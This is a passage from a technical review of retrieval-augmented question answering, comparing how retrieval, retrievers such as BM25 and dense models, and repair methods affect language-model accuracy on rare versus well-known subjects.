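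Both groups also ran a control in which the language model wrote its own background passage before answering. On PopQA, this raised davinci-003's accuracy, but it stayed low on unpopular subjects. On WiTQA, self-written passages helped the larger models by up to 4.1 points, while real retrievers helped the small and medium models by up to 49.2 points. Writing a passage first therefore helps a little by prompting the model to recall what it knows, but rare subjects need outside information.

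### When the gain is larger on well-known subjects

The PopQA result depends on both the reader and the retriever. *RPDR* reports exact-match accuracy on PopQA for several readers, grouped by subject frequency (10 to 100, 100 to 10,000, and over 10,000). The table shows closed-book accuracy and the gain from each retriever in percentage points, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Reader | Condition | Well-known subjects | Middle group | Rare subjects |
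|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Closed-book | 18.2% | 14.4% | 11.3% |
| | Gain with BM25 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| | Gain with Contriever | +20.9 | +10.3 | +7.9 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Closed-book | 29.9% | 21.6% | 11.9% |
| | Gain with BM25 | +0.2 | +7.6 | +12.8 |
| | Gain with Contriever | +9.2 | +13.3 | +11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed-book | 50.3% | 36.4% | 22.7% |
| | Gain with BM25 | −7.7 | −4.6 | +7.8 |
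| | Gain with Contriever | +2.4 | +5.1 | +7.0 |

With GPT-3.5, both retrievers help most on rare subjects, which is the usual finding. BM25 makes the answers about well-known subjects almost 8 points worse.

GPT-J with Contriever shows the opposite, gaining nearly 21 points on well-known subjects and only 8 on rare ones. GPT-J has memorized little about any subject, so it has almost as much room to improve on well-known subjects as on rare ones. The hit rate therefore determines where it gains more. Contriever's top ten passages contained the answer for 80% of the questions about well-known subjects but only 52% of those about rare ones. With BM25, whose hit rate is higher on rare subjects, GPT-J gains most on those.

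A weak reader with a dense retriever can gain less on rare subjects than on well-known ones, even on simple factual questions. Most of the early tests that found larger gains on rare subjects used either BM25 or a reader that could already answer many questions about well-known ones. A result from one pairing of reader and retriever doesn't carry over to another. If a team replaces its reader with a better one, the gain on well-known subjects will probably shrink first, and it may turn negative.

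### Rare facts about famous subjects

Maekawa and colleagues use two counts that, unlike page views, can separate a famous person's well-known facts from the obscure ones. They split the WiTQA questions at the median of each count, which was 12 facts for the subject alone and 5 for the subject together with the relation.

When both counts were high, the GPT models scored above 80% without documents, and only small models needed retrieval. When both were low, even the GPT models did poorly, and retrieval helped every model.

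When the subject was rare but its relation common, Llama 2 and the GPT models answered correctly about as often as BM25's top passage contained the answer, or more often. Large models can therefore remember the best-known fact about an obscure subject better than a simple search finds it. The subject appears in at most 12 facts here and the relation in more than 5 of them, so the questions in this group are about whatever Wikipedia mentions most often for that subject, and it isn't surprising that models remember this too.

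Questions that paired a famous subject with a rare relation had the lowest hit rate of the four groups, below 60%. Many passages mention the subject, but few concern the fact in question. A tester who sorts questions by subject alone would put these in the well-known bins and might blame the reader model for their poor results.

The finding about rare subjects depends on the retriever. Maekawa and colleagues also tried two dense retrievers, GTR and BGE, whose developers had trained them on question-answering data about Wikipedia. In all four groups, the top passages from GTR and BGE contained the answer more often than any model answered correctly without documents. Memory had an advantage over search only with BM25 and Contriever. Results from those two are probably the better guide for a datastore unlike any retriever's training data, such as a company's internal files.

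### Do larger models learn rare facts?

Retrieval will help less if the next generation of models can recall rare facts without it. In 2022, two teams working independently reached different conclusions about whether those models would be able to.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found that larger models were barely better at answering questions about rare subjects. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and davinci-003, probably about thirty times as large as the 6-billion-parameter model, scored 19%. Nearly all the improvement from size was on popular subjects. The paper attributes earlier, more hopeful results to test sets full of famous entities.

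Kandpal and colleagues tested the BLOOM models on questions from Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents. When they plotted accuracy against the logarithm of model size, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line (*R*² = .98), so each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about the same amount. But the line was so shallow that a model would have to be enormous to match people or a strong system trained for the task.

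Their paper gives two different figures for the model size required, 10^15 parameters in the introduction and more than 10^18 in the section on scaling. These are about 5,700 times and 5.7 million times the size of BLOOM-176B. Both are extrapolations far beyond the models the team measured, which spanned a factor of about 300 in size, and the trend line has to bend at some point because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Like the other team, they concluded that retrieval was the more promising way to deal with rare facts.

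The two results also came from different tests. Kandpal and colleagues compared models from one family trained on the same corpus, while the PopQA figures compare GPT-Neo with GPT-3, whose training corpus is not public. A question with 50 relevant documents may also be much less obscure than one of the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA.

Research from 2026 mostly supports steady progress. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topics had millions of published works and the narrowest fewer than 50. An automatic checker compared the title, authors, year and other details of each reference with online catalogues and gave it a score between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the results:

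quality = σ(*α* · log₁₀ *P* + *β* · log₁₀ *S* + *γ*)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 60% of the variation across four model families, and 74% to 94% within single families.

Smith and colleagues motivate it with an idea from interpretability research. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. A concept's signal grows stronger the more often the concept is mentioned. Interference is lower in larger networks, falling roughly as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of dimensions available for facts. The model recalls a concept once its signal is stronger than the interference. They could not test these assumptions separately, so they present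 this as an account consistent with the data.

In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.22 to the quality score in the Llama family, while a tenfold increase in a topic's published works added about 0.08 across families. These figures suggest that a model ten times larger makes up for a topic having several hundred times fewer works. This estimate is much more optimistic than the BLOOM line. However, the test is easier than a question with one right answer, because any ten real references count and a broad topic has far more than ten.

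The S-shape may also explain part of the old disagreement. Making a model larger helps little at the bottom of the curve, where the model knows almost nothing about a subject, and helps most when the quality score is near one half. For every model of 2022, the least popular PopQA questions may have been at the flat bottom of the curve, with the Natural Questions further up.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the number of obscure facts a model knows to estimate its size when the developer keeps that secret. The method could work only if larger models learn more of these facts.

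### Facts that models have stored but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the older tests do not distinguish between two kinds of failure. A model may never have stored a fact, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to produce it when asked.

To separate the two, they took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. For each fact, they gave a model the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They then asked plain questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction would be where the band Oasis played its first gig, and one in the other would be which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a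 fact as known only if the model passed all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. For the strongest models, popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall. Reasoning first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most on rare facts and reversed questions.

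All of these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in pre-training and may favour. Models may not store a fact at all if it appears only on one club's website. Requiring models to pass all four questions also makes recall look worse than an ordinary test would.

Reasoning raises closed-book accuracy, especially on rare facts, so a tester who turns it off for the closed-book condition but leaves it on when the model reads documents will overstate the gain from retrieval on rare subjects. Many failed searches return text about the subject that doesn't contain the answer, which is also what the storage test gives a model. This is more speculative, but such text might help a strong model recall the fact and answer correctly. However, evidence from older reader models and GPT-5 Mini suggests that models rely too much on poor passages, so a tester needs to measure accuracy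 after failed searches separately for each model.

Recent models still recall few facts about rare subjects without retrieval. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 entities into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, and measured recall, the share of the known facts about an entity that a model produces. GPT-5.4's recall was .24 in the least popular group, .29 in the middle and .39 in the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2's recall was similar, at .26, .28 and .36. Llama 4 Scout stayed below .09 in all three groups, again as one would expect of a model with little knowledge of any subject. GPT-5.4 produced fewer of the known facts about obscure entities, but its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, hardly changed with popularity (.76, .75 and .79).

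### Newer tests with documents

In *ADAM*, Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2025) tested models on the lives of about 1,650 people from around the world. They sorted the people within each country into three tiers by how many views their English Wikipedia articles had. The questions are multiple-choice and range from recalling a date to evaluating a person's work. In the retrieval condition, they searched a database of four million biographies for the person, first by exact name and then by similarity, with nationality and birth date as filters.

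Cekinmez and colleagues conclude that retrieval narrows the gap between obscure and famous people but doesn't close it. Without retrieved documents, GPT-4 scored about 65% on questions about the least viewed people and above 90% on the most viewed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, barely exceeded 20% on the least viewed and reached 50% to 60% on the most viewed. With documents, most of the commercial models' scores rose above 95%. Qwen's scores rose from below 40% to well above 70% on people in the middle and upper tiers.

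The gap in practice is probably wider than the one they measured. The team built the test from the database, so it covers only people who have an entry there. For the lowest tier, they chose the most viewed person in each cluster of similar people, which left out the most obscure. The multiple-choice format also lets a model recognise an answer it couldn't have produced itself.

Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026), in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, measured exposure for pairs of entities, which is closer to Kandpal's method. They took 1,500 Wikidata facts, such as where someone studied, counted how often the two entities share a sentence in Wikipedia, and then formed three groups of 500 facts. The table shows exact-match accuracy for Mixtral, the strongest of their five readers when given no documents. The last two rows are calculated from those accuracies.

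| | 20 or more shared sentences | 5 to 19 | Fewer than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | 57.2% | 38.4% | 16.2% |
| With documents | 67.4% | 69.2% | 56.8% |
| Points gained | 10.2 | 30.8 | 40.6 |
| Errors removed | 24% | 50% | 48% |

Retrieval raises accuracy by four times as many points on the rarest facts as on the most common ones, and it removes twice the share of errors. Accuracy is still lower on the rarest facts, but retrieval narrows the gap from 41 points to almost 11.

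This system is more elaborate than the earlier ones. It merges the rankings from BM25 and a dense retriever, adds paraphrases such as "alma mater" to the search, and has GPT-4o mini summarise ten passages before they go to the reader model. Some of the gain may come from knowledge that GPT-4o mini adds in its summaries. But retrieval also helped more on rare facts with RECOMP, an older system. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 gained 13 points on the most common facts and 33 on the rarest. With RECOMP, it scored well above Mixtral without documents on the rarest facts (40.8% against 16.2%) but below it on the most common (52.2% against 57.2%).

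The middle group did slightly better with documents than the group with the most shared sentences. To find out why, Alam and colleagues read the top ten passages for 20 facts from each group. On average, 2.65 passages stated the relation for the middle group and only 1.9 for the most common facts. Frequent names are often ambiguous, so a search for "Storni" returns passages about both Alfonsina Storni and Segundo Rosa Storni. Some correct answers also failed the exact match because of punctuation, as when the answer key has "W E B Du Bois". The hand count is small, but it is consistent with the fall in gold-passage accuracy on common facts in Natural Questions and with WiTQA's low hit rate for rare facts about famous subjects.

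None of these studies both sorts questions by popularity or exposure and gives documents to the newest models. Calderon and colleagues and *Beyond Questions* sort facts by popularity and test models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, but without documents. Alam and colleagues and *RPDR* sort by exposure and add documents, but they test models no newer than Llama 3.1. Cho and Lee gave documents to GPT-5 Mini but did not sort their questions by exposure. The trend from GPT-J to GPT-3.5 suggests that stronger models will gain little from documents on well-known subjects, but how much they gain on rare ones has to be measured.

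### Why single-fact questions favour retrieval

Nearly all of these tests ask for one fact about one named subject, which makes retrieval easier. As with the question about Arve Furset, a rare name is a strong signal for BM25, and the reader model only has to copy a few words from one passage. A rare subject also tends to have a short article and little competing material, whereas a search about a famous subject must choose among hundreds of passages.

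The choice of datastore also favors retrieval in these tests. PopQA takes its subjects from Wikidata and its popularity figures from Wikipedia, so every subject has an article in the encyclopedia that the system searches. WiTQA takes its facts from Wikipedia's text. These tests therefore largely remove one of the main reasons retrieval might fail on rare topics, which is that the datastore has nothing about them. A hospital or small company that searches its own files could still have this problem.

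*When Not to Trust Language Models* acknowledges that its two test sets are synthetic and that nobody had firmly established how far the results apply to naturally occurring knowledge. Maekawa and colleagues and the *RPDR* team both leave questions that combine several facts to future work. Such questions could change the result substantially, because each additional fact is one more that the search could fail to find.

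The worked example with invented numbers assumed a hit rate of 85% for well-known subjects and 40% for rare ones. If a question needs two facts and the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding both is about 72% for well-known subjects and 16% for rare ones. With the other figures unchanged, the gain would drop from 11 points to about 8 on well-known subjects, and from 26 points to about 6 on rare ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because closed-book accuracy would also fall on harder questions. But they show that an advantage for rare subjects on single-fact questions can disappear when the questions need a second fact.

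## Testing whether the search finds documents on rare subjects

A low hit rate on rare subjects can mean the datastore contains nothing about them, or that the retriever ranks the relevant passages too low. The two causes need different fixes, so a tester first has to tell them apart.

### Missing documents and missed documents

This doesn't require the retriever. For each question the search missed, the tester runs a plain text search over the whole datastore for the subject's name and the accepted answers. There are three possible results:

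- No passage contains the name, so the subject is missing.
- Some passages contain the name, but none of them contains an answer. The fact is probably missing, although it may be in a passage that calls the subject "she" or "the band".
- A passage contains both. Someone should read it, since a name and an answer can share a passage by accident. If it states the fact, the search missed it.

The text search needs every known spelling of the name. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Iranian architect whose name can appear as "Seyhun" or "Houshang Seyhoun". If the datastore used only the second spelling, a tester who searched only for the first would wrongly conclude that it has nothing on him.

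For some questions, the datastore lacks a passage with the answer and the retriever would miss one if it were there, so adding documents won't fix them. To find these questions, the tester can add a gold passage to the datastore and repeat the search. If the search still doesn't return the passage, the question has both problems. The added passage should resemble its neighbours in length and in where it states the fact. Fayyaz and colleagues found that dense retrievers give higher scores to short passages and to passages that state the fact at the start, so adding a single sentence would make the search look better than it is.

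In the system that answers questions about pictures in *Salient Knowledge Pathways*, missing entities caused about twice as many failures as entries the search missed. Other causes included questions that needed several facts (15% of the 1,200 failures) and ambiguous questions (9%).

Accuracy on the same set of questions fell steadily as entities became less popular, from 74% for those whose Wikipedia articles had more than 10,000 monthly views to 66%, 54% and finally 41% for those with fewer than 100. A competing system fell almost as far, from 71% to 40%, so the team attributes the drop to the datastore. That is plausible, but the drop could also occur because language models know less about obscure entities or because the pictures are harder to identify. The team didn't split the 1,200 failures by popularity, so we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. This is also a workshop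 paper, and the team acknowledges in the appendix that some of its figures disagree, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Why dense retrievers confuse rare names

BM25 handles rare names well because of how it weights words. In a common version of the formula, the weight of a word is

ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

where *N* is the number of passages in the datastore and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a datastore of 21 million passages, a surname that occurs in 20 of them has a weight of 13.8. A word that occurs in 15 million has a weight of 0.3. A passage's score adds up these weights for the words it shares with the question, adjusted for how often each word occurs and how long the passage is. The formula involves no learning, so it works equally well for a name that nobody had written down before last week.

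A dense retriever has to learn to tell names apart. It splits an unfamiliar name into fragments that also occur in many other words, and summarises the whole passage in one vector. Training moves each question's vector closer to the matching passage and away from other passages. If a name never came up in training, no example has moved its passages away from those about similar people. This is probably why the question about Arve Furset returned passages about other vaguely Nordic figures.

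*RPDR* describes a question about the birthplace of John XIX, an eleventh-century pope from Rome, for which the dense retriever Contriever ranked highest a passage about John X of Antioch, a patriarch born in Syria in 1955. BM25 gives "XIX" a high weight because the word is rare.

BM25 is weaker on famous names than on rare ones. A famous name occurs in thousands of passages, so BM25 gives it less weight, and matching it does little to distinguish the passage that answers the question.

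### Rare names or rare questions

Sciavolino and colleagues demonstrated the problem early on with their EntityQuestions dataset. They built its questions from up to 1,000 facts for each of 24 relations, such as birthplace or headquarters, taken from a collection that matches each fact with a sentence in Wikipedia. Since the answers were in the datastore, a low hit rate mostly reflects failures of the search. The table shows how often one of the top 20 passages contained the answer. DPR is the dense retriever, trained on Natural Questions.

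| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Where was … born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Who is …'s child? | 19.2% | 85.0% |

DPR scored 16 points higher than BM25 on the kind of question it was trained on, but 22 points lower on the new questions. When Sciavolino and colleagues sorted the subjects of three question types by how common they were, DPR did well on the most common subjects and quickly got worse as they became rarer. BM25's results changed less. DPR also generally did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones.

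Another of their experiments shows that rare names are only part of the problem. They trained DPR further on up to 8,000 questions of a single type, with no words shared between the training facts and the test facts. The hit rate on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost as high as BM25's. Training on a differently worded version of the question worked just as well. So a dense retriever can distinguish names it was not trained on if it has been trained on that type of question.

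Most of the improvement came from changing the passage vectors. Updating only the part of DPR that encodes passages gave 72.8%, while updating only the part that encodes questions gave 45.4%. The extra training spread out the vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions, which had been close together. DPR's earlier training on Natural Questions had probably done little to separate the vectors of short biographies.

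A similar effect appears in systems that search a network of linked facts instead of text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, counted how often correct and incorrect results involved rare paths, the least frequent fifth of the chains of relations in the training data. With one retriever, rare paths accounted for 55.5% of the errors on a standard test and 17.9% of the successes.

A tester who finds a low hit rate on rare subjects should compare rare and well-known subjects within each type of question. If the hit rate is low for both, the retriever probably had too little training on that type of question.

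### Hit rates of newer retrievers

*RPDR* compares BM25 with much newer dense retrievers, including NV-Embed and Gemma, which build on large language models. The table shows how often the top ten passages contained the answer, using the same three frequency groups as the earlier table of the paper's accuracy results. The last two rows show the paper's own retriever, with and without a step that sends some questions to BM25.

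| Retriever | PopQA, rare | PopQA, middle | PopQA, well-known | Entity-Questions, rare | Entity-Questions, middle | Entity-Questions, well-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% | 48.3% | 41.9% | 55.0% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 42.9% | 53.4% | 57.3% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% | 48.4% | 57.1% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 66.9% | 88.7% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 70.5% |
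| RPDR | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% | 54.6% | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| RPDR with BM25 | 79.1% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 58.4% | 59.5% | 61.8% |

On PopQA, BM25 still beats every off-the-shelf dense retriever on rare subjects. On EntityQuestions it only about ties with the best of them.

Stronger dense retrievers have also widened the gap between rare and well-known subjects. NV-Embed's hit rate on PopQA is 10 points higher than Contriever's for well-known subjects but less than 3 points higher for rare ones, so the gap grows from 28 points to 35. On EntityQuestions, it grows from 14 to 23. A team that upgrades its retriever and checks only the average hit rate would see the improvement but miss the wider gap.

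The RPDR retriever is Contriever with extra training on selected examples. Its training has four steps:

1. Generate question-and-answer pairs from Wikidata facts, and keep a pair only if BM25's top 1,000 passages contain the answer.
2. Train a second model to reconstruct a text from its Contriever vector.
3. Keep the pairs whose question and answer the second model can reconstruct correctly, on the theory that Contriever can learn these names.
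4. Train Contriever on the selected pairs, 22,000 of them for PopQA.

The reported improvements on PopQA's rare subjects, 19.5% over NV-Embed and 11.9% over BM25, are differences in percentage points (74.5 minus 55.0, and 74.5 minus 62.6). The relative improvements are 35% and 19%.

Most of the gain comes from the extra examples, not from their selection. Training on the same number of pairs drawn at random from the generated pool raised the hit rate from Contriever's 52.3% to 66.8%, and selection added the remaining 7.7 points. But the quality of the examples also matters, because training on pairs that the second model could not reconstruct lowered the hit rate on well-known subjects from 80.0% to 65.8%.

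The generated questions follow templates similar to those of the test questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the question types, as it did for DPR. The team checked this by training on pairs about subjects of all levels of popularity, and the answers on rare subjects were then about as good as with plain Contriever. This suggests that training on rare names also contributes to the gain. But the paper gives the upper limit for a "rare" subject as a million monthly page views, which hardly any article reaches, so it is unclear how much the two sets of training pairs differed.

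The method also leaves out some of the hardest names. Of the 50 failures the team examined, 72% involved names with a complex form or unusual characters, such as Ernő Noskó. The second model can't reconstruct these names either, so the selection step drops them from the training data.

### Scoring entities before anyone asks about them

These tests need questions with known answers, which a new datastore rarely has. Taghavi and colleagues propose a Retrieval Probability Score, which estimates from an entity's vector how likely a retriever is to miss it. They calculate the score in five steps:

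1. Draw entities at random from Wikidata and keep those with an English Wikipedia article. The first paragraph of the article represents the entity.
2. List the entities that Wikidata links directly to the target. For a church called St. Martin's, one might be Romanesque architecture. Each linked entity serves as a query, again in the form of its first paragraph.
3. For each query, build a pool of 800 candidates, consisting of the target and 799 random entities that have no direct link to the query.
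4. Rank the pool by closeness to the query's vector, and count a hit if the target is in the top 50.
5. The score is the share of the queries that produce a hit.

A random ranking would score about .06 on average, since 50 is 6.25% of 800. Contriever averages about .11. Taghavi and colleagues conclude that Contriever misses nearly 90% of the chances to retrieve a typical entity.

This score is better treated as a measure of how well a retriever connects an entity to related ideas than as a sign that it would miss 90% of questions. It tests whether a paragraph about Romanesque architecture leads to St. Martin's Church, but a user asking about the church normally names it. PopQA's questions do name the subject, and on its rare subjects Contriever's top ten passages contained the answer 52% of the time, although it was searching all of Wikipedia. For many retrievers, the score also uses a vector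 averaged over the words of the name alone, whereas a search with Contriever uses an average over the whole passage.

Taghavi and colleagues then trained small models to predict the score from the entity's vector alone. The predicted scores correlated with the measured ones at .64 to .78 across eight retrievers. The models also put 65% to 80% of entities into the correct band (low, middle or high). The 80% figure, for Contriever, overstates how well the method works because most of Contriever's entities are in the low band. On average across the three bands, its model placed only half of a band's entities correctly.

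The repair, called ARGUS, takes place before any search. A program finds the names in each document and predicts their scores. For each name with a predicted score below .3, BM25 retrieves two opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. The system then either adds each paragraph to a separate copy of the document or has a language model write a single copy with short explanations in brackets after the names. The original stays in the datastore alongside the copies.

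The test used three collections of difficult searches, in which the relevant document often shares few words with the query. Results were measured with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the results. Adding whole paragraphs raised average nDCG by 3.4, 6.8 and 1.7 points on the three collections, from low starting values, mostly between 5 and 30.

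Much of the gain comes from explaining the names. With the retriever BGE-M3 on one collection, nDCG was 21 without the repair, 22 with random Wikipedia paragraphs, 31 when the team explained every name, and 36 when they explained only the low-scoring names.

### Whether a low score means a rare subject

Taghavi and colleagues argue that retrievers have a systematic problem with rare subjects, but their main analysis sorts entities by a score without comparing that score with popularity or exposure. The score depends heavily on the retriever. In one collection, a threshold of .3 flagged 95% of the names for BGE-M3, too many to distinguish rare names from common ones, and 57% for another retriever. Before using the score as a sign of rarity, a tester can check it against how often a few hundred of the scored names appear in a public corpus.

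Several other properties of a passage can lower its rank. For each comparison, Fayyaz and colleagues built 250 pairs of passages that differed in one respect. Dense retrievers gave higher scores to passages that were shorter, mentioned the subject earlier, repeated its name or spelled it exactly as the question did. These properties often affected the score more than whether the passage contained the answer. When a passage without the answer had several of these advantages, even the best retrievers ranked the passage with the answer above it less than 10% of the time.

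None of this depends on rarity, but it may affect rare subjects more. One example is Wonyong Sung, a South Korean engineer whose entry comes at the end of a passage listing people called Won-yong. A famous engineer would also have passages that begin with his name. If a rare subject's only mention is in a list like this, the retriever has no better passage to return.

### Passages that contain the expected answer

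A dense retriever is built from a language model, so it keeps some of that model's knowledge. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether this knowledge affects the ranking. One of their questions is about the citizenship of Mukul Roy. The language model inside the retriever rates "India" as a more likely answer than "Bulgaria". The retriever then scores two sentences, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and the same sentence with "Bulgaria".

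The sentence with the expected answer scored higher 62.5% of the time with DPR, 72.3% with Contriever and 94.6% with the largest model tested, an eight-billion-parameter embedding model from the Qwen3 family. If the expected answer had no effect, that figure would be about 50%. The difference in retrieval scores tended to be larger when the language model preferred an answer more strongly, with correlations between .21 and .52 across all eight retrievers.

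Preferring India isn't a mistake here, because it is the true answer. A harder test compared "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", which addresses the question, with "Mukul Roy died in India", which doesn't. DPR ranked the irrelevant sentence higher in 36.6% of cases, and the largest Qwen3 model in 65.0%. These rates come from short artificial sentences and only from cases where the language model already preferred the true answer, so they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary searches. They also varied widely between types of question.

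Avigad and colleagues found the same tendency in a natural collection, using questions with several correct answers. All the retrievers ranked passages with an answer familiar to the language model above passages with an equally correct but unfamiliar one.

They did not sort subjects by exposure, but the bias towards expected answers probably helps well-known subjects and hurts rare ones. The expected answer is usually correct for a well-known subject, so the bias leads the search to useful passages, but for a rare subject it is a guess. For someone with a Norwegian name, a language model may well give Oslo a higher probability than Askvoll as the birthplace, and the retriever would then favour passages that mention Oslo. This could be one reason stronger retrievers have improved most on well-known subjects.

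The bias can also inflate hit rates, because a text match would count "Mukul Roy died in India" as a hit for the question about his citizenship. Retrievers that favor expected answers will return more such passages, mainly for well-known subjects. A tester should read a sample of the hits in each exposure bin before concluding that a search works much better on well-known subjects.

### Choosing a repair

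If most failures come from missing documents, the datastore needs more documents. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* added about 140 million passages generated from Wikidata and live lookups in Google's Knowledge Graph for unknown names. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 52.7% on the less viewed half of the entities and from 70.1% to 71.4% on the more viewed half. The paper states that this closes 55% of the gap between the halves, but by these figures the gap shrank by about a quarter, from 25 points to 19. The additions took up about 180 gigabytes. An organisation with its own files may do better by asking its staff for documents on the subjects the text search showed to be missing.

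If the search misses documents that are in the collection, the simplest change is to retrieve more passages. On the rare subjects in EntityQuestions, BM25's hit rate was 48.3% with ten passages and 63.5% with twenty. RPDR's training achieved a smaller gain over BM25 with ten passages. On PopQA's rare subjects, however, BM25's hit rate rose only from 62.6% to 66.8%. The reader model also has to process the extra text, most of which is irrelevant.

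Hybrid search uses BM25 and a dense retriever together. RPDR trains a small classifier to send each question to one or the other. This raised the hit rate on PopQA's rare subjects from 74.5% to 79.1% and left it unchanged on well-known ones. On EntityQuestions, the hit rate rose 4 points on rare subjects and fell 1 point on well-known ones.

Many systems merge the two rankings instead. A common rule gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adds them up. If BM25 ranks the only passage about an obscure musician first and the dense retriever doesn't return it, the passage gets 1/61 points, or .0164. A passage that both methods rank 61st gets 2/121, or .0165, and so ranks higher. If enough passages score higher, the correct one drops out of the results. For rare names, it is safer to reserve a few places for BM25's top passages, regardless of how the dense retriever ranks them.

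Retraining makes sense when a datastore has a few question types that users ask often. The DPR experiment suggests that several thousand generated questions per type can be enough. However, training on birthplace questions reduced DPR's hit rate on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%. When the original questions were mixed into the training, that rate fell only to 70.8%, but the hit rate on birthplaces reached only 52.0%. A team that retrains should keep a test set of its users' ordinary questions and run it before and after. Where rare question types cause most of the errors, another option is to give rare paths more weight during training, as Li and colleagues did.

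Adding background text to documents, as ARGUS does, requires no retraining and is the most promising fix when users describe a subject without naming it. But it needs a reference source that covers the names, and the rarest names are the least likely to be covered. For example, a company's internal project name isn't in any encyclopedia, so BM25 would still return the two closest paragraphs, and the system would add background about something else to the document.

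## Testing whether the model uses the documents it is given

Even when the search returns the right passage, the model can still give the wrong answer. It may repeat what it learned in pre-training, or it may take the wrong detail from the passage. How often a subject appeared in pre-training could affect both errors, in opposite directions. One passage may not be enough to change the model's answer about a subject it saw thousands of times, so documents would help less on well-known subjects. But the model may also be worse at following a name through a text and copying it if it has hardly ever seen that name, which would make documents help less on rare subjects.

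### How far a passage moves an answer

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores for this. Both compare the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer with and without some text, the context, in front of the question. The persuasion score ψ belongs to a context *c* and a question *q* about some entity:

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) · ln [p(*a* | *c*, *q*) / p(*a* | *q*)], summed over all answers *a*

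Each answer contributes the logarithm of how much the context multiplied its probability, weighted by its probability with the context. The score is zero if the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score χ belongs to the question alone, and is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

χ(*q*) = Σ p(*c*) · ψ(*c*, *q*), summed over all contexts *c*

Suppose a passage raises the probability of the right birthplace from 10% to 90% for an obscure composer. If we count all wrong answers as one outcome, the persuasion score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76. For a famous composer, a similar passage raises the probability from 80% to 90%, and the score is only 0.04, although the model ends up equally accurate on both. So a low score can mean either that the model made little use of the passage or that it already gave the right answer a high probability.

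Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as capital or official language, from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each relation they used 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented, such as "Udo König". They wrote 600 one-sentence contexts per relation, six about each entity. A third of these were plain statements, a third were emphatic ("Definitely, the capital of…"), and a third were negations. They put open-ended and yes–no questions to six models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family trained on the Pile.

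For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open, and in 61 when they were yes–no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none. Du and colleagues also counted how often each entity appears within 50 words of its answer in the Pile. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −.23. Rare entity–answer pairs had susceptibility scores from low to high, while the most frequent pairs had only low ones.

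This is limited evidence about relevant passages, because only six of the 600 contexts behind each susceptibility score mention the entity in question. The score therefore reflects how easily irrelevant statements change an answer as well as how well the model uses relevant ones. This is partly a warning for retrieval systems, because a passage about another Norwegian musician is more likely to change the answer about Arve Furset than a passage about another president is to change the answer about George H. W. Bush.

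### Facts that change

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tested the idea on more natural text. They took questions from PopQA, found a Wikipedia snippet that states each answer, and made a copy of each snippet with the answer replaced by a similar entity. Three models, each with about seven billion parameters, answered every question with no snippet, with the original snippet and with the altered copy. Their persuasion score groups whole answers by meaning, whereas Du's uses only the probabilities of the next token.

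For Llama 2, the correlation between a subject's page views and this score was .10, which explains about 1% of the variation. Answers about popular subjects moved slightly more, the opposite of Du's result. The number of times Wikidata editors had changed the fact correlated more strongly with the score (−.27, about 7% of the variation). Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the training data contains several competing answers to questions about frequently changed facts, so a new passage has less effect.

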